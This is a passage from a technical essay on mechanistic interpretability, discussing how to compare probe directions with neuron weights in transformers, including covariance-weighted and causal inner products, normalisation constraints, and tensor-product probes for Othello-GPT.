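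Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that we can't convert a probe direction into a feature direction consistently in all coordinates without extra structure, such as an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles). The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations can provide this structure. When we stretch the stream, $\Sigma$ becomes $D\Sigma D^\top$, so $p^\top \Sigma\, w_{\text{in}}$ and the covariance-weighted cosine between a probe and input weights don't change. The corresponding cosine between $f$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ uses $\Sigma^{-1}$.

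These weighted cosines equal ordinary cosines after whitening, which rescales the stream so that it varies equally in every direction. Whitening is also a choice, and it depends on which texts supply the activations. $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives great weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Probe training may also depend on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, gives a different probe after the coordinates are stretched.

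### What normalisation prevents

In a real transformer, most stretches are impossible to compensate for exactly. RMSNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, and most stretches change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Rotations preserve length, so it is still possible to compensate for them, as *ARO* (2026) explains.

The learned gains restrict this freedom further. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay separate from the weights, one can generally only reorder the stream's entries and flip their signs. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, one can reorder the entries but only flip all the signs together. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights makes full rotations possible again. In seven models, allowed changes altered the output scores by about 0.0001 at most,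 but flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by over 100.

The skip connections impose another limit. They pass the stream on unchanged, so every layer must use the same coordinates. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that even rescaling the stream by a different factor at each depth would require a multiplier that ordinary transformers lack.

Rotations, reorderings and sign flips all preserve cosines, so the cosine between a probe and a neuron is a definite property of the trained model. This makes the objection from stretching weaker for transformers than for Cain's networks. The objection still applies, though, because the gain also stretches the space, and one can compute the cosine either before or after applying it.

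Suppose the gain is $(2, 0.5)$, a neuron's input weights are $(1, 1)$, and a probe trained after the gain is $(1, -1)$. The cosine between the weights and the probe is 0. Folding the gain into both vectors gives $(2, 0.5)$ and $(2, -0.5)$, which have a cosine of 0.88. Both cosines are correct, and the neuron and the probe still compute the same numbers (up to the normalisation scale). Researchers should therefore state whether they take the cosine before or after the gain. The covariance-weighted cosine is nearly the same either way.

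### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the inner product based on meaning. They start from the model's last step, which computes the score of each word $y$ as $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's output vector. Multiplying all the $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and all the $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every score unchanged. This can change the angles between vectors, but it doesn't change the training objective, which depends only on the scores.

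Their remedy is to require that concepts which can vary independently be perpendicular. For example, one can change a word from English to French without changing it from male to female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. They call an inner product with this property causal. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept gives no information about the other. This leads to

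$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary.

The same matrix converts between reading vectors and writing directions. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" is a reading vector, because its dot product with $\lambda$ indicates which of the two words the model gives the higher probability. Multiplying it by $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives a writing direction, and moving $\lambda$ along it changes the words' relative probability without affecting independent concepts. This plays the same role as multiplying a probe by $\Sigma$, but the matrix is computed from the vocabulary instead of a set of texts. One would use $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ to compare a probe with input weights and $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ to compare a feature direction with output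 weights. Park and colleagues found support for their approach in LLaMA-2, but they did not compare probes with neurons.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that the method only covers binary concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and the two tokens in a pair may differ in several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't naturally extend to features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious opposite.

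A more serious objection is that concepts will look independent under the causal inner product whether or not they are. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where the theory predicts they shouldn't. This is expected by chance, because the causal inner product amounts to whitening the output vectors, and unrelated directions in thousands of evenly used dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

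There may also be no single correct inner product. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses the KL divergence between the model's output distributions to derive a geometry with two sets of coordinates, connected by a nonlinear map. How to convert between them depends on the context, whereas $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the same for every context.

The causal inner product is also less suited to neurons in early or middle layers, because it comes from the last step of the model. Those neurons mostly affect later layers, which may be sensitive to different directions. The covariance of the activations at the neuron's own layer is a more natural choice, but it measures how the residual stream varies, not which variations matter to later layers.

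### Othello probes built from shared parts

Even with the right units and a good measure, the result depends on which probes one trains. An ordinary set of Othello probes has a separate direction for each state (mine, theirs or empty) of each of the 64 squares, or 192 in total. Nothing in this set reflects that "D1 is mine" and "D1 is theirs" concern the same square.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $g_c$ for each state, and a linear map $M$ that turns the stream vector $x$ into a matrix. The score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

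$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top M(x)\, g_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was 99% accurate and had 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Since the score is linear in $x$, each combination of square and state still has one direction in the stream, and these directions were very similar to the separately trained ones. Simple compression doesn't explain this, because keeping only the 80 main directions of the separate probes took as many parameters but was only 85% accurate.

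The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, although the probe's training never specified which squares are adjacent. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors. It explained only 24% when the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same board positions, so the structure doesn't come only from the method or the game.

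For neurons, this suggests that a match with one square's probe may come with weaker matches for nearby squares, because their directions share parts. Counting every square above a cosine threshold could then exaggerate how much of the board a neuron reads. Neither a square vector nor a state vector is a direction in the stream, so neither can be compared with a neuron directly. But one could express a neuron's input weights as a combination of the map's 104 directions, arranged in a 52-by-2 table, and check whether the table is the product of one square pattern and one state pattern. A neuron that detects the player's own discs anywhere along a line would pass this test, while neuron 1393, which requires different states on three different squares, would not.

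Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and states separately. Editing the residual stream with their new probe changed the model's moves as intended, but so did editing it with the ordinary probes, so these results don't favour either description. They also didn't compare the new probe with any neuron's weights.
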